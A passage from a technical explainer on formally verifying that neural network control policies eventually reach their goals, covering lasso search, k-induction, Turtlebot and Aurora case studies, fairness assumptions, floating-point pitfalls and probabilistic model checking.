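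Developers of such tools compare them every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for neural controllers of continuous and hybrid systems (hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches). The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found that tools ran up to ten times faster than the year before, for example JuliaReach and NNV on a control problem called TORA. Five tools took part in 2025. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. Faster computation helps with finer splitting, but as the example shows, a tenfold speed-up may add only a few steps to the horizon.

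### Aurora: progress within a few steps

Work on progress requirements for trained policies is only a few years old. An early example was Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data. Eliyahu and colleagues wrote a tool, whiRL, that could search for lassos. They noted that a running counter in the state prevents any exact repetition, even if the rest of the system repeats. For such systems they offered a weaker query, which looks for a run that avoids good states for a chosen number of steps. Like query 1, it can show only that progress is late.

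They also formulated two progress requirements for Aurora. The first version of whiRL could not prove them, because it could only search for violations. Amir and colleagues proved both later that year with whiRL 2.0, using the k-induction query from the previous section.

Aurora has 48 ReLUs in a single hidden layer. Its input consists of the ten most recent measurements of three quantities:

- the latency gradient, which measures whether packets are taking longer and longer to arrive
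- the latency ratio, which compares the current delay with the shortest one so far
- the sending ratio, which compares the rate at which packets leave with the rate at which they arrive.

A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative output lowers it. Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten measurements, and adding this overlap to the constraints greatly reduces the number of possibilities.

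The first requirement is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if the network stays in excellent condition, meaning a nearly constant delay close to the minimum and a sending ratio of exactly 1. whiRL 2.0 proved this in a few seconds at k = 2, so Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two steps as long as conditions stay excellent.

The second requirement is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor. The proof succeeded at k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Going from two copies of the network to five (96 ReLUs to 240) increased the time from seconds to hours, although the two queries also describe different conditions.

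Every state counts as a possible start here, so the proofs hold whatever happened before. A counterexample would have been harder to interpret, because it might have contained a history of measurements that no real network would produce.

The proofs are narrower than the names of the requirements suggest. "Poor" conditions mean that the sender transmits packets at least twice as fast as they arrive, while delays stay close to the minimum. This can happen in a network that has little room to store waiting packets and drops them instead. The proof does not cover ordinary congestion with long delays. Both proofs also apply only while the stated conditions last, and a rising sending rate may itself end excellent conditions.

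"Raises its rate" also doesn't mean that Aurora ever uses the available capacity, because any positive output counts, however small. The earlier study found that Aurora can lower its rate after a history of excellent conditions. A controller that alternated between small increases and larger decreases would satisfy the first requirement while sending less and less data.

### A robot that turns on the spot

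In 2023, researchers used the same kind of solver to look for failures in policies that had done very well in training. Their robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot 3, had to reach a target without a map. Its policy received nine numbers: seven distances from laser sensors, the direction of the target and the distance to it. The policy had two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and chose between moving forward and turning 30 degrees left or right.

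The researchers selected 780 policies that had succeeded in at least 96 per cent of training episodes, 260 trained with each of three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the value of each action, REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly, and PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update.

Without a map, the researchers could not easily express "the robot reaches its target", so they looked instead for in-place loops, in which the robot keeps turning and never moves forward. The sensors are 30 degrees apart, the same angle as one turn, so each turn shifts the measured distances to the neighbouring sensors and only one reading is new. The researchers could therefore describe several steps without describing the room.

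A left turn followed by a right turn brings the robot back to its original position and readings. Since the policy is deterministic and the surroundings do not move, the robot will repeat these two turns forever. The query for this loop needs only two copies of the network. Twelve turns in the same direction make a full circle, so that query needs 12 copies, with the 384 ReLUs counted earlier. The researchers also checked for three kinds of collision in which the robot drives into an obstacle although it could have turned away. These checks needed only one copy.

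| Training algorithm | Policies with a left-right loop | Full-circle queries that found a loop | Policies with a possible collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 44.8% | 260 of 260 |
| REINFORCE | 145 of 260 | 30.7% | 256 of 260 |
| PPO | 214 of 260 | 12.4% | 236 of 260 |

Of the 780 policies, 778 failed at least one of the six checks. Both policies that passed were trained with PPO. No algorithm was best at everything, since PPO policies had the fewest full circles but many more left-right loops than REINFORCE policies. More training did not reliably help. The researchers saved each policy at five stages of training, and in 21 cases for DDQN, ten for REINFORCE and one for PPO, a later version had a full circle when an earlier one had none.

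The full-circle percentages leave out queries that did not finish. One-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and 12-step queries hours. With a 12-hour limit, 9.6 per cent of all 4,680 queries timed out. All of these were full-circle queries, and they made up about 29 per cent of that group. For REINFORCE, 125 of the 520 queries (24 per cent) found a circle. If every unfinished REINFORCE query would also have found one, the share would be about 46 per cent.

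A policy that succeeds 96 per cent of the time can still fail many checks because the checks cover every combination of sensor readings, while training covers only the situations the robot meets. A counterexample shows that a robot in a certain position would turn for ever, but not that the robot would reach that position from its usual starting points. Some loops also depend on small details. In one simulated example, the robot was caught in a left-right loop, but adding an obstacle to its left changed the sensor readings enough for it to escape and reach the target.

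The researchers therefore ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and reproduced both collisions and endless turning. This confirms that such failures can occur with real sensors and motors, which are never perfectly repeatable. The tests were demonstrations and did not measure how often a robot would get stuck in normal use.

A policy that passed all six checks might still never arrive. It could drive round the room in a wide circle, because the loop queries covered only turning on the spot. It could also be too cautious, because a robot that stays far from every obstacle cannot reach a target next to one. One of the two policies that passed needed twice as much clearance straight ahead as the other before it moved forward.

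The study also tested whether exact search was worth the extra computation. Gradient-based search, which repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that brings the network closer to a failure, is much faster, but it found 1,421 collision violations while the exact solver found 2,126. Gradient-based search also cannot prove that there are no violations when it fails to find any.

### Policies with memory

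The navigation robot's policy had no memory, but Hosseini and colleagues tested recurrent policies, which also pass a hidden state from each step to the next. They compared the computation needed using Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags in changing wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The requirement was that the craft's angle be within a certain bound at step t, not that the craft land.

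The comparison covers three methods. A 2019 method first converts the recurrent network into a larger network without memory. A 2023 method encodes the recurrent network directly, and the new method adds bound propagation to simplify the exact problem. The ranges below cover three angle bounds, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Steps | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
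| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | at most 0.1 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

At five steps, the new method was at least about 150 times as fast as the 2019 method, which timed out from step 6 onwards. Hosseini and colleagues say the new method is around ten times as fast as the 2023 method for larger numbers of steps, but by their own figures it was only about four times as fast at ten steps.

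Even the new method took at least roughly eight times as long to check ten steps as to check five. The standard version of Lunar Lander simulates 50 steps per second, so ten steps cover a fifth of a second of flight. If the time continued to grow eightfold every five steps, checking one second of flight would take about 200 years. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows why a somewhat faster computer or solver would not be enough to check a landing from start to finish.

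A second experiment did test an "eventually" requirement, that a policy swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. The requirement was F (y ≥ 1 − ε), where y is the height of the free end, 1 is the highest point, and ε was set to 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 or 0.01. Hosseini and colleagues searched for proofs and lassos up to depth 20. Bound propagation alone settled no case, so they needed the exact solver every time.

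For a policy with ten recurrent neurons, the searches took between 32 and 183 seconds. With 20 neurons in one layer, they took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. With two layers of ten, the search for ε = 0.15 took 8,626 seconds and the other three timed out, so those requirements remain undecided. The ten-neuron policy was the fastest to check, but Hosseini and colleagues found that it performed worst.

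A proof for ε = 0.01 would also prove the property for the three larger tolerances, and a genuine counterexample for ε = 0.15 would refute all four. A proof would show that the pendulum reaches the top region on every run of the approximate model, but not that it stays there. Anyone relying on a reported lasso should replay it as a single run, because the published pseudocode can report a loop even when no single run repeats a state.

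The difficulty depends on more than the number of neurons. In a third experiment, policies had to keep a pole balanced on a cart forever, which is a safety property. For a policy with two layers of 16 neurons, the solver found an inductive invariant within two steps and proved the requirement in under 12 seconds for every angle bound. For a policy with the same 32 neurons in one layer, two of the four searches timed out. If a suitable invariant exists, proving a property for all future steps at once can thus take much less computation than a long unrolling.

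In the last experiment, two or four agents had to move to landmarks. Hosseini and colleagues checked bounded versions of "always eventually at a landmark" (GF) and "eventually always at a landmark" (FG), with bounds of up to nine steps. Checking time grew almost exponentially with the bound. According to the printed formulas, the FG version was true and the GF version false, which is impossible. If an agent stays at a landmark for t consecutive steps, starting within the first t steps, then every window of t steps that also starts then overlaps with its stay, so the GF version must be true too. The two labels were probably swapped, which would mean that the agent kept coming back to a landmark but did not stay.

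### Wider input ranges, but only one step

Some recent work checks a wider range of inputs instead of more steps. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of the same policy on slightly different inputs. One policy it tests, Pensieve, chooses the picture quality of a streamed video. If the measured network speed goes up and everything else stays the same, Pensieve should not choose a lower quality. Their tool, diffRL, checks this over the whole operating range. They say earlier studies of such systems checked only around individual points chosen by an expert.

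diffRL divides the question into one query for each forbidden pair of choices, such as high quality before the change and low quality after it. If any of these pairs is possible, the requirement is false. Zangooei and colleagues send the queries to three solvers that work in different ways, with a limit of ten minutes each. Different solvers succeeded on different queries, so the combination settled more than a single solver would have.

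Pensieve and Aurora both receive a history of measurements, and Zangooei and colleagues also allow histories that rarely or never occur. As with Aurora's progress proofs, allowing these histories doesn't invalidate a proof that the requirement holds. But if the solver returns an unrealistic counterexample, the user has to narrow the permitted inputs and run the check again.

Each of these checks concerns a single decision, so none of them covers eventual progress. As Zangooei and colleagues point out, a policy that always makes the same choice would pass them. For example, a navigation policy that turned left whatever its sensors measured would pass but never reach its target.

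## Can a policy fail without ever repeating a state?

A policy can fail without ever repeating a state if the state can take infinitely many values. In a finite model, an endless run must eventually return to an earlier state, so every failure has a lasso-shaped counterexample. But most models of a robot's environment use real numbers for positions, speeds and angles, so a run can keep passing through new states forever without reaching the goal.

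### A robot that circles its target

Suppose a robot starts one metre from its target and has to come within half a metre of it. With the target at the origin and the robot at (x, y), each step under its policy gives

x′ = (3x − 4y)/5,  y′ = (4x + 3y)/5

This moves the robot about 53 degrees around the target. Its distance stays the same, because x′² + y′² = x² + y².

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
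| x | 1 | 3/5 | −7/25 | −117/125 |
| y | 0 | 4/5 | 24/25 | 44/125 |

The robot always stays one metre from the goal, so it never arrives, and it never returns to an earlier position. At step 1, the numerators of x and y leave remainders 3 and 4 when divided by 5. The next numerators are 3·3 − 4·4 = −7 and 4·3 + 3·4 = 24, which leave the same remainders, as do the numerators at every later step. The numerator of x is therefore never divisible by 5, so the denominator of x at step n is exactly 5ⁿ. This denominator is different at every step, so no position repeats. Geometrically, each step turns the robot by an irrational fraction of a circle.

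A bounded search is inconclusive for this robot. At every depth k, some run has not yet reached the goal, but no run forms a lasso. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, in *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive*, warn against treating the absence of lassos as a proof, because a requirement can be false in an infinite-state system even if no lasso violates it.

### When the model and the program disagree

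A robot starts one metre from its target and halves the distance d at every step. If the goal is d = 0, the robot never reaches it in real arithmetic, because after n steps d is 2⁻ⁿ metres, which is positive for every n.

A computer that runs the same calculation can give the opposite answer. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, has a smallest positive number, 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, which d reaches at step 1074. Half of that lies exactly midway between 0 and 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, and the standard rounding rule turns it into 0. The program therefore reaches the goal at step 1075. Other number formats and rounding rules change the result again:

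| Arithmetic | What happens to d | F (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | stays positive and never repeats | false |
| Double precision, standard rounding | becomes 0 at step 1075 | true |
| Double precision, rounding up | stays at 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ from step 1074 on | false |
| Single precision, standard rounding | becomes 0 at step 150 | true |

Rounding can also prevent a simulated robot from reaching its goal. Suppose a simulator stores the robot's position in millimetres in 32-bit single precision. The robot moves 1 mm per step towards a target 20 km away, so in exact arithmetic it arrives at step 20,000,000. But single precision cannot represent 16,777,217. When the simulator adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216, and the robot stays there for ever.

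Which verdict applies depends on what d represents. If d is a variable in a program, the proof should model the program's arithmetic. If d is a physical distance, real numbers are the better model, and rounding affects only the policy's calculations. The goal d = 0 is then also stricter than necessary. If the robot only has to come within a millimetre of the goal, it arrives at step 10 in every row of the table.

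Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, point out that a network using floating-point arithmetic has only finitely many inputs and outputs. If the environment's state is also finite, as in a simulator, every failure has a lasso, but finding it may take far too long. The simulated robot above, for example, takes more than 16 million steps before it first repeats a position.

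### Why no algorithm can decide every case

In real arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it eventually reaches its goal. Hosseini and colleagues prove this using Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever stops, and earlier work showed that recurrent neural networks can simulate any Turing machine.

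The proof uses an environment whose next state is the policy's last action, so the network does all the computing. The requirement is F (a₁ > c), meaning that a₁, the first component of the action, eventually exceeds c, a fixed number between 0 and 1. Hosseini and colleagues cite a result that no algorithm can decide for every recurrent network whether it meets this requirement.

It may seem odd that a network with a fixed number of neurons can have unlimited memory. A well-known construction by Siegelmann and Sontag stores a whole stack of bits b₁, b₂, … in the digits of one number:

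s = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/16 + (2b₃ + 1)/64 + …

For example, the bits 1, 0 give s = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The network can work with this stack using simple arithmetic:

- To put a bit b on top, it computes s/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Adding a 1 to the example gives 61/64.
- To read the top bit, it computes ReLU(4s − 2) − ReLU(4s − 3). The result is 1 if s is at least 3/4 and 0 if s is below 1/2.
- To remove the top bit, it computes 4s − (2b₁ + 1), which turns 61/64 back into 13/16.

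Two stacks can hold the machine's entire memory, one for each side of the place where it is currently reading.

No stack gives a value from 1/2 up to 3/4. This gap is essential because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and cannot jump from 0 to 1. According to Hosseini and colleagues, an earlier undecidability proof for policies without memory failed because it required building such a jump from ReLUs. Removing the policy's memory does not avoid the problem, because the environment can store the two numbers and show them to the policy at the next step.

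The construction needs unlimited precision. It uses two binary digits to store each bit, so a double-precision number, with 53 significant binary digits, has room for only about 26 bits.

The result also implies that every sound method for proving non-arrival must miss some policies. Each closed loop in the proof has a single run, so if it arrives, an exact simulation will eventually show this. If some method could also confirm every case of non-arrival, running it alongside the simulation would always give an answer, which the result rules out.

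In practice, tools can still settle most problems in some collections. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (Rosarius, 2026) compared five tools on four requirements for each of 318 C programs, modelled with unbounded integers. One requirement was a plain "eventually" formula, F (x < −64 ∨ x > 63), which says that a variable x at some point leaves the range from −64 to 63. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, the new tool, MoAT, proved this for 16 programs, refuted it for 295 and left seven undecided. Across all four requirements, MoAT settled 1,222 of 1,272 cases, and the next best tool, MuVal, settled 1,212.

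MoAT refutes a requirement by searching for a part of the program that can run forever, even if the variables take new values on every pass. Many of the 295 refutations may have been easier, because a program that stops stays in its last state forever, which is an ordinary loop. None of the results show that these tools could handle a neural policy.

### False loops

A failing run may never repeat a state exactly, so a test could count a state as repeated if it is close enough to an earlier one. With a tolerance of 2 cm, this gives the right answer for the circling robot. After 61 steps the robot is 1.6 cm from where it started, so the test reports a loop, and the robot does in fact never arrive.

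But suppose each step also brings the robot 0.01 per cent closer to the target. After 61 steps it is 1.7 cm from its starting point, so the test reports a loop again. The robot is actually spiralling inwards, and it comes within half a metre of the target at step 6,932. The closed loop can repeat everything that followed a state if that state recurs exactly, but the small difference in a near repeat may be the robot's progress.

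Solvers can introduce a tolerance without the user noticing. Gurobi, the solver that Hosseini and colleagues use, by default accepts constraint violations of up to one millionth. If the robot that halves its distance has to get below 10⁻⁷, it reaches its goal at step 24. But its distances at steps 19 and 20 differ by less than a millionth, so the solver may treat them as equal and report a lasso at depth 20. Recomputing the lasso with exact fractions would expose this error.

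Hosseini and colleagues' published pseudocode can also report false loops, as the corridor example showed, because it compares the sets of states at two steps instead of following one run. The paper's correctness proof has the same gap. It assumes that if a state belongs to both sets, a single run visits it twice.

The problem disappears if there is one initial state and the environment is deterministic, because each set then contains a single state. With a range of initial states, overlaps are hard to avoid. If a robot can start anywhere along a one-metre stretch and moves 10 cm per step, each set overlaps the next by 90 cm.

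Mandal and colleagues ran into false loops when they tried to prove that a spacecraft would dock with another. They divided a range of positions and velocities into box-shaped cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first could lead to the second in one step. If the arrows formed no cycle and no path left the grid, the spacecraft would have to reach the docking region. They could ignore an arrow from a cell to itself if the velocity in that cell always carried the spacecraft out eventually.

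The method did not work. As Mandal and colleagues divided the cells further, they found longer and longer cycles. Every cell also had a path that led out of the grid. On one such path, the spacecraft approaches its target through the first three cells, then gains velocity in the opposite direction and drifts to the edge. They regarded this path as spurious and abandoned the grid.

We can conclude little about the policy from these cycles. Each arrow in a path may depend on a different state within a cell, so the path may not correspond to any run. Refining the grid also quickly increases the computation needed, because the spacecraft's state consists of four values.

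In their work on rlive, Cimatti and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a loop among cells can be false. One reason is that a run can follow the loop only a limited number of times. Suppose a robot moves one metre to the right at each step, and one cell covers positions from 0 up to 2 metres. The robot can move from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, so the cell has an arrow to itself, but no run can follow this arrow twice in a row. Splitting the cell in half removes the arrow.

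The other reason is that runs can follow the loop any number of times, but not for ever. Suppose a robot may start at any distance from its target and comes one metre closer at each step. Any division of the distances into finitely many intervals leaves one interval with no upper limit. A robot that starts far enough away can stay in that interval for a million steps, but it eventually leaves. Using smaller intervals doesn't remove the loop, because one of them still has no upper limit. To rule out the loop, a tool has to show that some quantity, such as the distance, cannot keep falling for ever.

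### Refuting arrival without a loop

An inductive invariant that contains no goal state proves that the policy never reaches its goal, even if no state repeats. For the robot that halves its distance, the set of all d > 0 is such an invariant. It contains the initial distance, half of a positive number is positive, and 0 is not in the set. For the circling robot, the circle x² + y² = 1 works because every step preserves the distance to the target.

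The circle also shows that a tool may be unable to express the invariant it needs. Hosseini and colleagues describe sets of states with linear inequalities, which give regions with straight edges. No such region can be used to prove that the circling robot never reaches the goal. Over time, the robot comes close to every direction around the target, so an invariant would have to be the same in every direction, with a round edge somewhere between the robot's path and the goal. Finitely many straight edges cannot form a round one. A tool limited to linear inequalities therefore cannot settle this case by unrolling, lasso search or an invariant, even though the robot's movement is linear.

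An invariant also requires every run to fail, while a single failing run is enough to refute F goal. Suppose a robot starts two metres from its target and halves its distance at each step, after which the wind may push it back by up to one metre. The goal is to come within 10 cm. In calm weather the robot arrives at step 5. But if the wind pushes it back by half a metre every time, its distances are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, which never repeat and always stay above 1 metre.

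The set of distances of at least 1 metre isn't an invariant, because the robot can leave it in calm weather. It becomes a proof of failure if we consider only the steps on which the wind pushes back by half a metre. Researchers who study programs that never stop call this kind of set a closed recurrence set. Cimatti, Griggio and Magnago, in *Proving the existence of fair paths in infinite-state systems*, give these conditions for a set and a selection of steps:

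- The set contains an initial state.
- From every state in the set, at least one selected step is possible.
- No selected step leaves the set.
- The system permits every selected step.

Together they guarantee an infinite run inside the set. If the set contains no goal state, F goal is false.

Some requirements need more than this. To violate FG p, which says that the robot eventually stays at its target, a run must be outside the target infinitely often. Cimatti and colleagues give a similar example, the claim that a bouncing ball cannot bounce upwards infinitely often. At bounce c, the ball leaves the ground at speed g/(2c), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and lands 1/c seconds later at the same speed. The next bounce reduces the speed to g/(2(c + 1)). The ball therefore bounces forever but never repeats a state, because each bounce is slower than the last.

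Two regions are enough to prove this. One contains the states in which the ball leaves the ground at speed g/(2c), for every c, and the other contains those in which it lands at that speed. Each state in either region leads to a state in the other, so the run loops between the regions without repeating a state. Cimatti and colleagues also check that the flight times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity. If they added up to two seconds, the model would fit infinitely many bounces into that time, and the run would not cover anything that happens afterwards.

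Cimatti, Griggio and Magnago (2021), in *Automatic discovery of fair paths in infinite state transition systems*, build such proofs from pieces they call funnels. A funnel has a source region, a destination region and a ranking function, which is a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Every run through the funnel therefore reaches the destination, although there may be no common limit on how many steps this takes.

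A robot could stay at its target for one step, leave for one step, return for two, leave again, return for three, and so on. It would violate FG p without repeating a state, because its memory holds an ever larger number. One funnel takes the robot from the target to a state outside it, with the number of steps remaining at the target as the ranking function. Another funnel takes it back. Each funnel's destination lies within the other's source, so the robot must leave the target infinitely often.

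In *LTL falsification in infinite-state systems* (2022), the same three researchers prove that a chain of funnels closing in this way is a valid refutation if a run can reach it, the system permits its steps and it passes through the required states. They also prove that every violation has such a chain, although a given logic may have no finite formula for it, as with the circling robot and linear inequalities. Their search starts from loops among cells, much like those in the docking study, but treats each only as a candidate. It first tries to show that the loop must end. If that fails, it looks for funnels that prove the loop can continue for ever.

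The tool in their work on fair paths needed people to supply the building blocks by hand, and they tested it on 43 problems involving software, physical systems and other transition systems. The later search can work without such hints. Neither study tested neural policies, where finding a suitable region could be much harder. But checking a region involves only one step at a time, so each check needs only one copy of the network, no matter how long the robot takes to get from one region to the next.

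## What must be assumed about the environment and chance?

Policy A always reaches cell 4 of the corridor because nothing stands in its way. Now put a door between cells 3 and 4. At every step the environment decides whether the door is open or shut. A robot in cell 3 can move to cell 4 only while the door is open, and otherwise it stays where it is. The model puts no other restriction on the door, so it permits this run:

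| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell under policy A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 for ever |
| Door | shut | shut | shut | shut | shut | shut | shut for ever |

The state at step 3 is its own successor, so the run is a lasso, and it refutes F goal. No other policy can guarantee arrival either, because the environment can keep the door shut whatever the robot does. To prove that the robot arrives, we have to assume something about the door.

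### Assuming that the door opens

A fairness assumption excludes runs on which the environment withholds some helpful event for ever. The simplest one here is GF open, which says that the door is open again and again, with no limit on how long it stays shut in between. The requirement becomes

GF open → F goal

Policy A satisfies this formula because it waits in cell 3 and goes through the next time the door is open. The lasso above is no longer a counterexample. A bounded search needs only the extra condition that the repeating part of the lasso must contain a state with the door open.

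Policy E goes through the door if it is open. If the door is shut, the robot steps back to cell 2 and then tries again. This policy can fail even if GF open is true, because the door may be open only while the robot is in cell 2. Two standard kinds of fairness avoid this by tying the door being open to the situation in which it would help. Let w mean that the robot is in cell 3.

- Weak fairness, FG w → GF (w ∧ open): if the robot stays in cell 3 from some step on, it finds the door open again and again.
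- Strong fairness, GF w → GF (w ∧ open): if the robot keeps coming back to cell 3, it finds the door open again and again.

| Assumption | Policy A waits | Policy E retries | Policy B always turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | may never arrive | may never arrive | never arrives |
| GF open | arrives | may never arrive | never arrives |
| Weak fairness | arrives | may never arrive | never arrives |
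| Strong fairness | arrives | arrives | never arrives |

Whether to assume weak or strong fairness depends on the door. If its sensor takes several seconds to detect a robot, policy E may leave too early every time. Weak fairness describes such a door correctly. Strong fairness would allow a proof that policy E eventually reaches its goal, even though it may never do so.

A log cannot settle the matter, because no finite run can confirm or refute a formula such as GF open.

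### Assumptions that exclude too much

An assumption that excludes too many runs can make a formula hold vacuously. Suppose the modeller shortens strong fairness to GF (w ∧ open). This excludes every run under policy A, including those that reach the goal, because the robot leaves cell 3 for good the first time it finds the door open. The formula GF (w ∧ open) → F goal is therefore true, but so is GF (w ∧ open) → G ¬goal.

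GF open → F goal would hold vacuously too if the model contained a lock that nothing ever releases.

To catch such errors, one can check that every reachable state has a continuation that satisfies the assumption. GF open passes this check in the original model because the environment can always open the door later. An assumption that passes also doesn't change which safety properties hold. A finite run that contains a collision still has a continuation that satisfies the assumption, so the collision still counts as a violation.

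The check cannot show that the assumption is realistic. If the caretaker locks the door every evening and the robot's battery runs out overnight, GF open may hold without helping the robot.

### The modelled environment and the real one

When a policy works from camera images, the environment model is hard to write down. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers an aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second. The aircraft's state is described by two numbers, its distance from the centre line and its heading error. But the network receives a picture from a camera on the right wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers, and nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures that look like a runway.

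Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a generator, to produce the pictures. Its inputs are the aircraft's two state values and two extra numbers for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that existing tools can analyse, with four numbers as input and a steering command as output. The extra numbers can take any value in their range, so the environment chooses the picture much as it chooses the position of the door. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre line within a few seconds.

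The proof covers every picture that the generator can produce. Applying it to a real aircraft requires several more assumptions. The 10,000 training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway, and the equations of motion assume a constant speed. The generator may also miss some of the training pictures, so Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each one to the nearest picture that the generator can produce. Small distances show that the generator covers the training pictures, but not that it covers pictures taken in rain or at another airport.

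This measurement matters because a poor generator can make the proof easier. One simplified generator that Katz and colleagues tried showed signs of mode collapse, meaning it produced too little variety. A controller has to handle fewer images from such a generator, so the guarantee covers less of what the camera would see.

### Replacing free choice with chance

Free choice allows every pattern of opening and shutting, however unlikely. If we know more about the door, we can use probabilities instead. Suppose that each time the robot tries to leave cell 3, it gets through with probability 0.1, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that it is still waiting after n attempts is 0.9ⁿ:

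| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 22 | 44 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of still waiting | 90% | 35% | 9.8% | 0.97% | 0.003% |

This chance approaches 0 as n grows, so the robot arrives with probability 1. But the run 0 1 2 3 3 3 … exists, and each finite part of it has a positive probability, although the whole run has probability 0. Arrival is sure if every run reaches the goal, which is what F goal has required so far, and almost sure if the runs that reach the goal have a total probability of 1. With this door, policy A's arrival is almost sure but not sure.

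In a model with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, almost-sure arrival depends only on which transitions are possible. The robot arrives with probability 1 exactly when every state it can reach has some path to the goal. Lowering the door's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 would keep arrival almost sure but raise the average number of attempts from 10 to 1,000.

The probabilities must not shrink too fast, however. Suppose the door rusts, so that the chance of getting through is 1/4 at the first attempt, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. It is never zero, but the chance that the robot never gets through is

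3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

The assumption that attempts are independent matters just as much. Suppose that 5 per cent of doors are broken and never open, while the others let the robot through with probability 0.1 at each attempt. The robot then eventually arrives with probability 0.95 rather than 1. After 44 failed attempts, the chance that the door is broken has risen from 5 to 84 per cent. Someone who assumed independent attempts, each with a 0.1 chance of success, would still expect to need only ten more.

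Chance can also enter through the robot. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) develops methods for three sources of uncertainty: noisy sensors, faulty actuators and policies that choose actions at random. Random choices can help a policy that would otherwise loop. In the corridor without a door, suppose policy B moves right from cell 3 with probability 0.01 and steps back otherwise. It visits cell 3 every second step, so it reaches the goal with probability 1, after about 200 steps on average. A solver that ignores the probabilities would still report the loop between cells 2 and 3.

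### Solving for the probability of arrival

Many policies reach the goal with a probability between 0 and 1. Probabilistic model checkers compute this probability using a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Fixing the policy leaves no choice of action, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

Suppose the corridor has no door but such a slippery floor that the robot moves left or right with probability ½ each. Cell 4 is still the goal, and cell 0 is now a stairwell from which the robot cannot return. Let xᵢ be the probability of reaching the goal from cell i. Then x₄ = 1, x₀ = 0, and each of the other values is the average of its two neighbours:

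x₁ = ½x₂,  x₂ = ½x₁ + ½x₃,  x₃ = ½x₂ + ½

The solution is x₁ = ¼, x₂ = ½ and x₃ = ¾. These equations account for runs of every length without unrolling.

For large models, most tools use value iteration. They start with 1 for the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly put the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations. Quatmann and Katoen (2018) explain in *Sound Value Iteration* that the result after k rounds is the probability of F[0,k] goal, that is, of reaching the goal within k steps. This leaves out runs that arrive later, so it can never exceed the probability of F goal, and the values approach the answer only from below.

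Knowing when to stop is hard. Tools have commonly stopped once a round changes no value by more than a small threshold, such as one millionth. Suppose a door opens with a probability of one in ten million at each step, locks permanently with the same probability, and otherwise stays shut. The robot eventually gets through with probability ½, but the first round changes its value only from 0 to 0.0000001, so the tool stops and reports that the robot almost never gets through. Quatmann and Katoen found a milder error in a small example whose correct answer was 0.75. With a threshold of one millionth, the widely used model checkers PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248.

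Interval iteration solves this by computing a second sequence that approaches the answer from above. It starts with 1 in every undecided state. For a robot that starts in cell 2 of the slippery corridor, the two sequences are:

| Rounds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.469 |
| Upper value | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.531 |

After two steps, a quarter of the runs have arrived, a quarter have ended in the stairwell and half are undecided. The lower value counts the undecided runs as failures and the upper value counts them as arrivals. The true probability lies between the two values, so the tool can stop once the gap is small enough. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), no such stopping rule was known until a few years earlier, and all model checkers used methods without a guarantee.

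*Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) decides whether the probability of arrival meets a threshold by checking that every value in the interval is at least that threshold, for example 0.9.

The upper sequence can get stuck above the correct value. Under policy B in the original corridor, the equations for cells 2 and 3 are x₂ = x₃ and x₃ = x₂. Any common value solves them, so if both start at 1, they stay at 1. The correct answer is the least solution, 0, just as F goal is the least solution of its one-step equation. A tool can prevent this by first finding the states with no path to the goal and setting their values to 0.

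If the MDP still contains choices, it may also have end components, which are groups of states where a run can stay forever although it could leave. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that the upper sequence often gives only the trivial bound of 1 in these states. The usual remedy is to merge each group into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of the group.

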